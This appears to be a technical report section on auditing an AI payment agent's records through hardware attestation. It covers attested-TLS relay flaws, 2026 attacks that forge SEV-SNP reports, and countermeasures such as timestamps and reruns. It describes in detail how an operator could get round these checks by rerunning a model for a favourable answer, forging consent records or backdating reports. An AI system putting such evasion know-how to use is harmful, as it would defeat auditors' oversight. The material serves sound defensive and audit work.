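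These definitions make the GPU's attestation optional because some tasks don't need a GPU. A verifier must require it when checking a language model's answer. Otherwise the company could attach an ordinary GPU, leave out the attestation and still pass the remaining checks.

### Separate statements for the model, the input and the answer

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, avoid the repeated hashing. Their system lets several parties put questions to a model about private documents that they don't want to show each other. It hashes the weights once at startup and then issues separate signed statements:

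model statement = Sign(H(weights), nonce)

input statement = Sign(H(input), nonce)

answer statement = Sign(H(system prompt, input statement, model statement, answer), nonce)

The system prompt is the operator's standing instruction to the model. The evidence should include it because model A may accept a forged invoice if the operator has told it to trust the supplier. The answer statement includes the statements about the model and the system prompt, so the operator cannot attach model A's statement to an answer from model B.

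Separate statements are useful when different people hold different pieces of the evidence. A supplier could confirm that the agent read the real invoice, and the model's developer could confirm the weights, without either seeing the other's data. Duddu and He write that a hash reveals nothing about a private input, but, as with payment records, this is true only if the input includes random bytes.

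Duddu and He tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on Intel TDX with an H100. Hashing the weights took 58 to 65 seconds at startup. In a test where several parties asked questions about one document, hardware attestation added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time. Using a signing key that the hardware attests only once reduced this to between 0.003% and 0.005%. For payments, that saving is too small to justify the risk of a stolen key.

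Because the software hashes the weights only once, the auditor must also trust it not to change them afterwards. If the software loads a new adapter while running, it must hash the model again and issue a new model statement. The tests used models that fit on one GPU, so they don't show how well the method works for a model spread across many.

### Answers that nobody can reproduce

If the auditor checks a record by giving model A the same invoice again, the answer could be different even if the record is accurate. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If model A accepts an invoice 90% of the time and asks for a manager 10% of the time, a rerun has a 10% chance of differing from an accurate record that model A accepted it.

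Software can always choose the most likely token instead, but small differences in arithmetic may remain. Computers round numbers, so the result of an addition can depend on its order. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

A GPU adds many numbers in parallel and may group them differently on another run or another machine, so the sums can differ slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

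Schnabl and colleagues ran the same quantized model on three processor setups with the same listed settings, including a fixed seed (the starting value for the random choices). Its MMLU score still ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%. They attribute the smaller differences to random sampling.

Sokolov distinguishes between showing where an answer came from and reproducing it. A hardware report can show that a measured system produced an answer, even if the system would not produce it again. For an auditor to reproduce the answer, the system would also have to record its sampling settings and the exact state of its random number generator, and the auditor would need software and hardware that do the arithmetic the same way. Recording the seed instead of the exact state is enough only if the system resets the generator before each answer and always uses the same algorithm.

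Random sampling also lets a dishonest company rerun a model until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose model A accepts a forged invoice only 10% of the time. If the company submits the invoice 20 times, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The company can then keep the favorable record and delete the others. The record it keeps would still be genuine, with the right model, GPU and image.

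The vetted loader can make this harder by numbering its answers and including the number in each record. The bank would keep the number that came with each payment. If one payment came with answer 40 and the next with answer 60, the auditor could ask the company for the 19 records in between.

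## Relayed connections and the missing proof of place

In the design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the payment agent encrypts its question with a public key from the loader's attestation document, so only the loader can read it. Other systems build the same idea into TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. A TLS server proves its name with a certificate, but the certificate doesn't show which software the server runs. Attested TLS adds a hardware report that the client can check before it sends anything confidential.

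### How attested TLS works

Suppose a supplier wants to send the payment agent an invoice with confidential prices, but only if the vetted agent will read it. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, explain how their platform, Cocos AI, sets up such a connection:

1. The supplier's software opens the connection and sends a fresh 64-byte nonce.
2. The guest generates a new key pair for this connection.
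3. The guest requests a hardware report with this value:

   REPORT_DATA = SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce)

4. The guest puts the public key and the report in a certificate and sends it to the supplier.
5. The supplier's software recomputes the hash, then checks AMD's signature, the measurement and the firmware versions. If everything matches, it completes the connection.

A matching hash shows that the measured guest supplied this public key. But TLS uses the certificate's key only to sign the opening messages, called the handshake. The secret that encrypts the invoice comes from a separate pair of temporary values, one from each side. The report doesn't cover those values, so it doesn't tie the guest to the encrypted connection.

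### Verifying one machine and reaching another

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors found two ways in which a client can connect to the wrong machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes one of them, diversion. In the protocols they studied, including one from Intel, hardware evidence replaces the ordinary certificate, so the client never checks the server's name. An attacker can therefore redirect the connection to any TEE in the world running the same software. If the attacker has broken into one such TEE, every client that relies on the protocol is at risk.

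In a relay, the client checks a genuine report from one machine but shares its encryption keys with another, which may not be a TEE. The supplier would see proof of the vetted agent and send the invoice to the attacker. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet analyzed this in a second paper, *Intra-handshake.fail*, accepted at ESORICS 2026. They assume that the protocol already prevents diversion and show that relaying remains possible. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results.

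The researchers used ProVerif, a program for the kind of symbolic analysis that Horvat applied to SEV-SNP's messages. They modeled TLS 1.3 connections in which only the server proves its identity, and tested this property:

if a client accepts report E on a connection with secret x, and the server issued E on a connection with secret y, then x = y

The property has three levels. At level 1, x and y are the secrets derived from the temporary values. At level 2, they are the keys that encrypt the client's part of the handshake. At level 3, they are the keys that protect the client's actual data, such as the invoice. A protocol that achieves one level also achieves those below it.

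The researchers tested seven choices for the data in the report. The TLS nonce is a random number that every client sends anyway, and the attestation nonce is a separate random number for the report. The early exporter is a value that both sides derive from the client's first message.

| What the report contains | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| TLS nonce | Meta's original design |
| Attestation nonce | None listed |
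| Early exporter | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's revised specification, a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF proposal |

All seven failed, and according to Miladinovic and colleagues none achieved even level 1.

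The attacker in this analysis controls the network but cannot forge a hardware signature or break a hash function. The attacker also needs the server's private key if the design includes the matching public key. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) shows that a design with only the TLS nonce fails even if no key is stolen. The assumption that fails for Cocos AI and Contrast is therefore that the private key never leaves the guest.

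The finding matters most where the key can leak more easily than through the guest's memory, because an attacker who can read that memory can do plenty of harm without relaying anything. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues give poor random numbers as an example. A flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors, CVE-2025-62626, could make an instruction signal success while returning values that were not random enough. An attacker might guess a connection key that a guest generated from such values. The hardware report would still be genuine, because the Secure Processor doesn't check how the guest made the key or who else has a copy. The researchers don't claim that this flaw exposed any particular attested TLS system.

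### How vendors responded

The vulnerability record for the relay flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. As reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), it covers only Cocos AI, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. Other vendors published their own advisories. This was the position in September 2026, according to Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues:

| System | Response |
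|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw in February, then published one advisory in March and two more in August |
| Contrast | Published an advisory on relaying in July; the researchers still consider it vulnerable |
| Meta's AI system | Changed what its report contains; the researchers still consider it vulnerable |
| Privasys | Published seven advisories and moved two libraries to attestation after the handshake |
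| Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype | The maintainers archived the code in July |

Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system, which processes WhatsApp data, without finding the flaw. Its reviewers had not used formal methods.

Miladinovic and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol's security depends entirely on keeping one key secret. They point out that an attacker would have to both break the guest's memory protection and intercept the connection, and even then could not forge a report for a different image. One of the August advisories for Cocos AI describes a simpler mistake, in which the verifier could accept an SEV-SNP report with an empty REPORT_DATA field.

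Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. The distinction is correct, though Anjuna has a commercial interest in it. In a relay, the hardware report still identifies the right software, but the client wrongly assumes that this software is at the other end of the connection.

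### Attesting during or after the handshake

Sardar's preferred fix is to request the report after the handshake, when both sides already share secret keys. The report can then include a value derived from those keys, which a machine on a different connection would not have. As of April 2026, Sardar knew of no attacks on this design, though that does not prove that none exist.

A report sent during the handshake probably cannot reach level 3, because the keys for the client's data depend on all the server's handshake messages, including the one that carries the report. The report would therefore have to contain a value that depends on the report itself. The researchers' repair for this kind of protocol reaches level 2.

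Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, want to keep the report in the handshake. Both sides then know about each other's software before any data flows, and applications need little or no change. Their report includes a value that depends on the opening messages and the server's key. With F for a function that derives one value from others, the formula is roughly:

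base = F(H(client's first message ‖ server's first message))

binder = F(base, H(server's public key))

Each side puts fresh random numbers in its first message, so a report from one connection doesn't match any other. Sheffer and colleagues say this prevents relaying. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues disagree because the formula contains no shared secret. The dispute seems to be about the server's private key, which Sheffer and colleagues assume never leaves the TEE, while their critics ask what happens if it does.

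Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues also argue that long connections need repeated attestation, so a system will need the later method anyway. This argument is persuasive for an agent that stays connected for days, but less so for a supplier who sends one invoice and disconnects. Diversion is less contentious. Sheffer and colleagues recommend countering it with an ordinary certificate alongside the hardware evidence, so that the client checks the server's name as well as its software.

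*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which makes the report cover the server's temporary value for the current connection. TLSLatch keeps the ordinary certificate check and works with existing applications and TLS libraries unmodified.

The IETF set up the SEAT working group to standardize attestation over secure connections. Sardar describes it as the first IETF group whose charter includes formal analysis. The document list in IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* shows that by late September 2026 the group had adopted only a draft on security goals and use cases. Both main protocol proposals, for attestation during and after the handshake, were still drafts by individuals.

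### What relaying means for stored records

Relaying doesn't break the link between the payment record R and its report, because the report contains R's digest. Relaying is a more serious problem for a company that signs every record with one attested key, because that arrangement depends on the same assumption as Cocos AI's connections.

An attacker who relays the supplier's connection could also change the invoice before passing it on to the real agent. The agent would then produce an accurate record of a false invoice. Nothing in the hardware report would look wrong, so the auditor would have to compare the invoice in R with the supplier's own copy.

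Even if a record is unaltered, the auditor can't be sure where it came from. Suppose the company ran the vetted image on a server in its own basement but says the agent ran in a cloud provider's data center in Frankfurt. MEASUREMENT could be the same in both places, and AMD's signature would be genuine.

| What the auditor wants to know | What an SEV-SNP report offers |
|---|---|
| Which software started? | MEASUREMENT, as far as it covers the software |
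| Which chip? | CHIP_ID, unless the host hides it or uses a VLEK |
| Which cloud provider? | A VLEK certificate, or CHIP_ID and a reliable list of the provider's chips |
| Which customer ran the guest? | Nothing by itself |
| Which building or country? | Nothing |

ID_KEY_DIGEST shows who approved the image. It doesn't answer the fourth question, because anyone with the image and a copy of the signed identity block can launch it.

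A chip identifier is useful only if the auditor knows where that chip is. SEAT participants have asked how a verifier would get the legitimate identifiers, according to Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues. A provider could publish a list, but the auditor would have to trust the provider to remove chips that it sold or moved. The list would not help with reports signed with a VLEK.

### How Proof of Cloud ties a machine to a data center

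*Proof of Cloud* proposes a second source of evidence. The processor's maker vouches for the confidential VM, and the cloud provider vouches for a TPM in the same server. Rezabek and colleagues call the design Data Center Execution Assurance. Suppose the payment company rents a whole server from a cloud provider and installs its own hypervisor. With Intel's technology, the process works as follows:

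1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the firmware, the host's kernel and the vTPM program. It records the results in PCRs 17 and 18 of the server's physical TPM.
2. The physical TPM locks the vTPM's signing key to those values, so the key is available only if the host started exactly that software.
3. The guest puts a hash of the vTPM's public key in its Intel TDX report.
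4. The auditor sends a nonce and receives the TDX report and a signed quote from the vTPM.
5. The auditor checks both signatures and the nonce, and confirms that the vTPM's key matches the hash in the TDX report. The boot measurements in the quote must also agree with those in the TDX report.
6. The auditor checks that the provider's certificate covers the physical TPM.

If the company later submitted a quote from another server, the vTPM's key would not match the hash in the guest's report. A server in the company's basement would have no TPM with the provider's certificate. To preserve this evidence for a payment, the guest could include the quote in R before hashing R.

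Rezabek and colleagues also describe a simpler version for ordinary rented VMs, where the provider runs the hypervisor and the vTPM. The guest or the auditor compares the two sets of boot measurements. This comparison alone is weaker evidence, because two machines that boot the same image should produce similar values. The auditor also has to trust the provider to run the vTPM properly.

In both versions, the proof of location depends on trusting the provider, because no instrument measures where the server is. The design assumes that the provider issues correct certificates, clears the keys from machines that leave the building, and doesn't tamper with its own hardware. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a large provider would lose far more in reputation than it could gain from such an attack. That seems reasonable when only one supplier's payment is at stake, but less so if a government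 could compel the provider to cooperate. If the TPM evidence is worthless, the auditor still has the ordinary TDX report.

The researchers proved in a formal model that the protocol resists relaying even when the attacker controls the host's software. They built a prototype on Google Cloud's bare-metal TDX servers and described its performance overhead as minimal.

The design doesn't yet support SEV-SNP. AMD's report lacks runtime registers like Intel's, so it has too little to compare with the TPM's measurements. AMD's launch measurement corresponds only to PCR 0, which records the virtual firmware, and many machines share the same value. A vTPM inside the guest's service module doesn't solve this, because it doesn't tie the guest to a particular host. Part of the design would still work, since REPORT_DATA can hold a hash of the vTPM's key, but the comparison in step 5 would be missing.

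### Who needs proof of place

The company that runs the payment agent doesn't need a hardware proof of location, because it already knows where its servers are. The bank and the manager don't need one either, because they can check the payment against their own records.

The auditor needs proof of where the server was if the company could have run the agent on its own hardware, because someone with physical control of a server may be able to forge its reports. In that case, a matching measurement is only as reliable as the evidence about who held the machine. A report signed with a VLEK may be enough if the auditor doesn't need to know which of the provider's buildings the server was in. For a VCEK report, the auditor could ask the provider to confirm that it owned the chip on the date of the payment.

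A supplier whose data must stay in one country has a stricter requirement. Before it sends the invoice, it needs to know where the server is and that the connection ends there. *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* (Sardar, 2026) argues against relying on confidential computing for national control of data because a connection can be relayed anywhere in the world. Proof of place would address only part of that concern, because the supplier could verify a server in Frankfurt and still send the invoice to a machine somewhere else.

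## Attacks that forged reports, and the records they put in doubt

A matching measurement is evidence about the payment agent only if the Secure Processor measured the right image and nobody else can sign in its name. In 2026 researchers published attacks that broke each of these assumptions. In one, Fabricked, genuine hardware signed a report with a false measurement. On the first generation of SEV-SNP processors, two researchers extracted the secret behind the signing keys. A third attack, StackWarp, changes a guest while it runs but leaves its report correct. A check that catches one of these attacks may miss the others.

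| | False measurement | Extracted secret | Changed guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the report identify the software that started? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the attacker claim newer firmware than the machine runs? | No, by design | Yes | No |
| Does updating the firmware help with later reports? | Yes, against flaws that AMD has fixed | No | Yes, against flaws that AMD has fixed |

### Fabricked

When a server starts, the Secure Processor sets up a table that records which guest owns each page of memory. The hardware uses this table to keep the hypervisor out of guest memory. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde showed that the Secure Processor relied on the chip's internal connections to deliver its data to the right place, without checking that the host could no longer alter those connections. A hostile host could therefore leave the table incomplete while SEV-SNP appeared to start normally.

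The three researchers, from ETH Zurich, tested this with a trusted image and an altered one. Before the attack, the altered image's report correctly showed a different measurement from the trusted image's, but after the attack, a new report showed the same measurement. The forgery succeeded every time. The researchers also switched a guest into debug mode after it had passed attestation, which let the host read and change its memory. This took an average of 1.6 milliseconds over 1,006 trials.

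In the payment case, the company could start an agent without the rule about managers and still give the auditor a report with the vetted agent's MEASUREMENT. The altered agent would request the report itself, so REPORT_DATA would match the payment record and the bank's nonce. The binding and pinning checks would both pass. The only warning would be a firmware version that AMD has since listed as vulnerable.

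The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the server's boot firmware, but no physical access. A company that owns its servers usually controls the hypervisor and may control the boot firmware, while one that rents an ordinary virtual machine controls neither. Some server makers block unapproved boot firmware, but that protection is separate from SEV-SNP, so the auditor shouldn't rely on it without other evidence.

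Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about the flaw on 3 August 2025. AMD released fixes to server makers between 26 November and 15 December, and published its bulletin on 14 April 2026 under the identifier CVE-2025-54510. The bulletin's summary mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but its table lists fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which cover Zen 3 to Zen 5. Tom's Hardware reported that the researchers had confirmed the attack on Zen 5.

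AMD rated the severity at 5.9 out of 10, with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. The confidentiality rating seems inconsistent with an experiment in which the host read a guest's memory.

### Did the fixes close the class?

Schlüter and colleagues proposed two repairs. The firmware could check that the routing settings are locked before it starts SEV-SNP, or the hardware could stop those settings from affecting the Secure Processor's access to memory. They couldn't tell whether the hardware repair would need a new generation of processors. In its bulletin, AMD attributes the flaw to a missing check of the lock, so its fix appears to be the firmware repair.

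The ETH Zurich group has since found more attacks of this type, which it calls interconnect corruption attacks (XCA). *BreakFAST* (2026) describes how a host could misuse the Secure Processor's privileges to change protected settings. *Staleus* (2026) describes how a host could make the Secure Processor use out-of-date data. Either attack let the host forge the measurement or switch on debug mode. *Mior* (2026) revisits the routing problem behind Fabricked.

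| Attack | When it became public | What the host must control | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Zen 5 |
| BreakFAST | May 2026 | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
| Staleus | August 2026 | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
| Mior | Autumn 2026 | Hypervisor and boot firmware | EPYC processors |

The researchers reported BreakFAST to AMD on 26 September 2025, two months before the first Fabricked fix came out, and AMD repaired both flaws in the same firmware packages. BreakFAST therefore doesn't show that the Fabricked fix failed. AMD also learned of Staleus that September. Together, the attacks show that the design had several independent weaknesses at once.

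Mior is stronger evidence that the problem remains. According to XCA, it passes the Secure Processor's startup checks but still leaves memory protections unset. XCA's page is dated 4 September 2026, but in November Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* described the attack as newly public.

The group argues that these attacks will be difficult to end with individual fixes. The settings involved are spread over dozens of interacting components, and XCA describes them as too complex to test exhaustively or verify formally at scale. The researchers who found the attacks have some interest in calling them a class, but four successful attacks in about a year support that description. A firmware version that is adequate for an auditor today may well be inadequate next year.

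### A signing secret that updates cannot replace

Versioned signing keys are supposed to limit the damage from flaws like these. AMD builds them from a chain of hashes. In simplified form, for one firmware component, with H as the hash function:

s255 = the chip's root secret

s254 = H(s255), s253 = H(s254), and so on down to s0

The key for version 29 comes from s29. Someone who breaks into version 28 obtains s28 and can hash it to get s27, but would have to reverse the hash to get s29. An old, vulnerable machine therefore cannot sign as a new one. But anyone who has the root secret can hash it 226 times to get s29, or a different number of times to get the secret for any other version.

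Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root secret from an EPYC 7413, a first-generation SEV-SNP processor. They exploited a flaw in the chip's permanent startup code together with missing protection for the stored secret. An attacker with this secret can forge a correctly signed report for any image and firmware version without running a confidential VM.

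When Shen and Qin reported the extraction in April 2026, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on the startup flaw AMD had disclosed in 2021. Asad and colleagues note that the weakness lay in the firmware, not in how the chip derives its keys. Both points are true, but they don't help the auditor much, because a host can reinstall old firmware, extract the secret and then install the current version. The versioned keys are meant to expose a return to old firmware, but they can't do that once the root secret has been extracted.

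Each chip has its own secret, so a secret extracted from a server the company holds cannot produce reports for a chip in a cloud provider's data center. The certificate chain also identifies the processor family, so an attacker cannot pass off a 7003-series chip as a newer one. But the company needs only one EPYC 7003 server to forge as many payment records as it likes. If the company has ever had control of such a server, the auditor should not accept reports from that server's chip without other evidence.

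### A true report about a compromised guest

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) found that a hypervisor could interfere with a running guest through a processor core they share. The attack affects Zen 1 to Zen 5 and needs simultaneous multithreading (SMT). In four demonstrations, the researchers recovered a private key, bypassed a password login, and gained full control of a guest in two ways.

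The guest's report remains accurate because the vetted image did start. An accomplice at the host could then take over the payment agent and have it record a consent that no manager gave. If the company requests a separate report for each record, the attacker can request one for the false record from inside the guest. The attacker can also sign the false record with a stolen copy of the key if one attested key signs all the records.

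AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw at 3.2 or 4.6 out of 10, depending on the scoring system, which is low for an attack that its discoverers say fully breaks the guest's integrity. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), AMD released microcode fixes in July and October 2025, before the attack became public in January 2026. Zhang recommended installing them and temporarily turning off SMT for guests that need high integrity. The auditor can check both, since the report gives the microcode version and PLATFORM_INFO shows whether SMT is on.

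*SKYFALL* describes another attack on running guests, in which a hostile hypervisor can read some of a guest's data from inside the processor. AMD has assigned it CVE-2026-40671. An attacker targeting the payment company's log would gain the most by reading a signing key.

### The dispute over physical attacks

The attacks described so far use software, but others require someone to tamper with the server's memory modules or put a device between them and the processor. BadRAM used altered memory modules to bypass SEV-SNP's protections and forge reports. AMD responded with a check at startup, which Battering RAM then evaded with a cheap device on DDR4 memory. TEE.fail attacked the newer DDR5 memory. Shen and Qin write that it extracted a key used in Intel's attestation and, on AMD machines, reopened a side channel that ciphertext hiding was meant to close. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack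 Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports another DDR5 attack, which feeds old encrypted data back to the processor.

AMD has declined to fix the weaknesses behind several of these attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, says that physical attacks are out of scope, as AMD had said of memory aliasing a month earlier. Asad and colleagues defend this position, pointing out that physical attacks require special equipment and possession of a running machine. Such attacks also need a different and much more expensive defense, which is generally the responsibility of whoever hosts the hardware, for example through guards and locks at the data center. They see the recent attacks as confirmation that AMD chose the right scope.

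This division of labor is reasonable for the customers AMD had in mind. A bank that rents a machine from a large cloud provider can expect the provider to control who touches the hardware, and the provider gains little by forging one customer's payment record.

Relying on physical security fails when an AI operator owns the servers and an outsider wants to check what the operator's systems did. The operator has the hardware, the time and a motive to tamper with it, and also employs the guards. Battering RAM's low cost also weakens the argument that physical attacks require special equipment. Shen and Qin add that some attacks on memory can be carried out through software alone on some machines, so the line between physical and software attacks isn't always clear.

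AMD has fixed some attacks that its threat model excludes. It added the check against BadRAM, and in August 2026 it announced that it had fixed the physical attack on the Secure Processor, despite calling that attack out of scope. These fixes help, but AMD does not promise to fix future attacks of this kind.

An auditor shouldn't adopt AMD's threat model just because AMD wrote it. If the company under audit owns the server, the auditor needs another reason to believe nobody tampered with it, such as hosting by an independent provider or sealed equipment that an outsider inspects. Without such a reason, a valid report shows little more than that the company either ran the vetted image or carried out an attack.

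### Choosing what to accept

For each report, the auditor's verifier can turn AMD's bulletins into a policy as follows:

1. Identify the processor family from the certificate chain and collect the bulletins for that family.
2. For each part of the TCB version, take the highest minimum in any relevant bulletin, and reject a report whose REPORTED_TCB falls below it.
3. Where a bulletin lists a mitigation bit, require it in both mitigation vectors, so that the guest had the protection from launch.
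4. Require SMT to be off if the microcode does not have the fix for StackWarp.
5. Check AMD's current list of revoked certificates, even if the company saved an older one with the report.
6. Repeat the check on old records whenever AMD publishes or revises a bulletin.

The policy's reliability depends on the bulletins. AMD (2026) revised its bulletin on BreakFAST on 24 September and removed the mitigation bits and TCB values without giving a reason, so a verifier can no longer look up a value there that proves the fix is present. AMD fixed Fabricked in the same packages, so meeting the minimum version for Fabricked suggests that the BreakFAST fix is also present, but the auditor cannot be certain that this minimum covers both. Neither minimum establishes anything about Mior.

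AMD can revoke a chip's certificate only after it learns that someone has extracted the chip's secret, and a company that extracted the secret from its own chip would have no reason to report it. A chip's absence from the revocation list is therefore weak evidence that its secret has not been extracted.

The date also affects what a version check can establish. Suppose the agent ran on an EPYC 9005 server:

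| When the agent made the payment | What the auditor can conclude about Fabricked |
|---|---|
| Before 26 November 2025 | AMD had released no fix, so even an honest company's report fails the check |
| 26 November 2025 to 13 April 2026 | A fix existed, but the public bulletin did not |
| From 14 April 2026 | The company could have known which version to require |

A failed check means that the host could have forged the report, not that the payment record is false. The auditor therefore has to ask who controlled the host. The record may still be convincing if the machine was at a large cloud provider. If the company ran the server itself, the auditor should treat the report as unproven and rely on the bank and the manager's consent system.

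Cloud providers need warning of a flaw so that they can install the fix before the flaw becomes public, but in confidential computing the provider may be the attacker, as Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge. For Fabricked, about four and a half months passed between AMD's first fix and its bulletin. An operator who studied the update during that time might have worked out the flaw before any auditor knew to look for it.

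### Reports signed after the event

An SEV-SNP report contains no date. Whoever extracts a signing secret can use it to sign reports about the past as well as the present. Suppose the company owns an EPYC 7003 server, and its agent pays a supplier 48,000 euros in March without a manager's consent. In June the company hears that an audit is coming and proceeds as follows:

1. It extracts the root secret from its server.
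2. It writes a new record, R′, with an invented consent and a date in March.
3. It takes the bank's nonce, N, from the original record.
4. It signs a report with the vetted agent's measurement, a firmware version that was current in March, and this value:

   REPORT_DATA = SHA-256(R′) ‖ N

The nonce doesn't reveal the forgery, because it was never secret and the bank remembers only that it sent N with that payment. Every signature and digest is correct. But if the bank kept a copy of the original report in March, the auditor can compare the two and see that they differ.

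A timestamping service can do the same job when no bank is involved. At the time of the payment, the company sends the service a digest of the record and the report together. The service adds the time and signs both:

timestamp = Sign(SHA-256(R ‖ report), time)

The service never sees the payment's details. If the company forges a report in June, it cannot get a March timestamp for the report unless the service cooperates or someone has stolen the service's key. Publishing the digests in a public log as well would make such backdating harder.

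The timestamp has to cover the report as well as the record:

| What the company had timestamped in March | What it can do in June with the extracted secret |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Forge a record and a report |
| Only the record | Forge a report for any false record that it timestamped in March |
| The record and the report | Nothing, unless it already had the secret in March |

The last row shows that a timestamp lets an auditor in 2028 consider only what the company could do in March 2026, rather than every attack found since the payment. But an extraction could have happened before Shen and Qin published, because someone else might have found the method first and kept it secret. Likewise, a timestamp does not protect against Fabricked if the company carried out that attack on the day of the payment.

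Timestamps also help reports keep some of their value after a revocation. Suppose AMD revokes the server's certificate in July. Without timestamps, the auditor has to distrust every report from that chip, since the company could have forged any of them recently. A report timestamped in March still has some value, especially if an independent provider held the server until May. The company should save the certificates and the revocation list with each batch of reports and have them timestamped too, so that the auditor can see what a verifier would have found at the time.

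The expense is small because one timestamp can cover a whole batch of records and reports. The company can still replace the records in a batch until that batch has its timestamp, so smaller batches are better for large payments.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on AMD

A single flaw can put years of hardware reports in doubt, so the auditor has reason to want evidence with a different root of trust. Signed receipts, repeated computation and cryptographic proofs don't require trust in AMD, but each covers only part of what the auditor wants to know.

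A receipt from the model's provider adds the least overhead. If the payment agent sends invoices to an outside model through an API, the provider can sign a digest of the question, the answer, the model's name and the time. An ordinary signature adds almost nothing to the model's response time. The company cannot forge the receipt, and the provider has little interest in the payment. But the auditor has to trust the provider about which model it used, and the provider may have a reason to substitute a cheaper one. The receipt also doesn't cover the agent's other code, so the company could obtain a genuine receipt for the invoice and then ignore the rule about managers. If the company runs the model itself, it has no outside provider to sign a receipt.

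Repeating the computation works well for the rule itself. The auditor can give the vetted code the same invoice and consent, confirmed by the supplier and the manager, and see whether it approves the payment. This needs no special hardware and takes a fraction of a second. It shows what the vetted code would have decided, but not that the company ran that code. That may be enough for many audits, because a payment that the rule allows is acceptable whichever program sent it.

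Rerunning the language model is less conclusive, because honest reruns can differ. Suppose model A disagrees with its own earlier answers on 2% of invoices, and the company secretly used model B for 5% of them. If a rerun with model A disagrees with half of model B's answers, the expected rate of disagreement rises to:

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.4%

In a sample of 100 invoices, the auditor would expect two disagreements from an honest company and four or five from this one, a difference that could easily be chance. In a sample of 1,000, the auditor would expect 20 and 44, which is hard to explain by chance. The larger test requires 1,000 extra model answers and access to model A's weights. Its result would show only that the company probably used another model for some invoices, not which model read a particular disputed invoice.

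A cryptographic proof can be much more precise. The company publishes a commitment to model A's weights, such as a hash, then proves mathematically that those weights, applied to this invoice, produce this answer. The auditor doesn't need to see the weights or trust any chip. The obstacle is the slowdown of several orders of magnitude that MIRI reported. If the model normally reads an invoice in three seconds, it would take 50 minutes at 1,000 times slower and more than eight hours at 10,000 times slower. Neither is feasible for a company that makes 100,000 payments a day.

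The company might produce a proof for one payment that ends up in court, and it can do this afterwards if it kept the exact weights, the input and the software's random choices. The proof would show that model A gives the recorded answer, but not that the company used model A on the day. A timestamped record would partly address this, because the company would have committed to the question, the answer and the model's hash before anyone disputed the payment. Proof systems may also do their arithmetic differently from a GPU, so a genuine answer might not match exactly.

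Hardware reports are still the only one of these methods that can identify the whole program at the time of the payment and take only milliseconds per record. The other methods are most useful where a forged report would do the most damage. An auditor could accept timestamped reports for routine payments, rerun the rule about managers on all of them, and reserve model reruns and cryptographic proofs for large or disputed payments.
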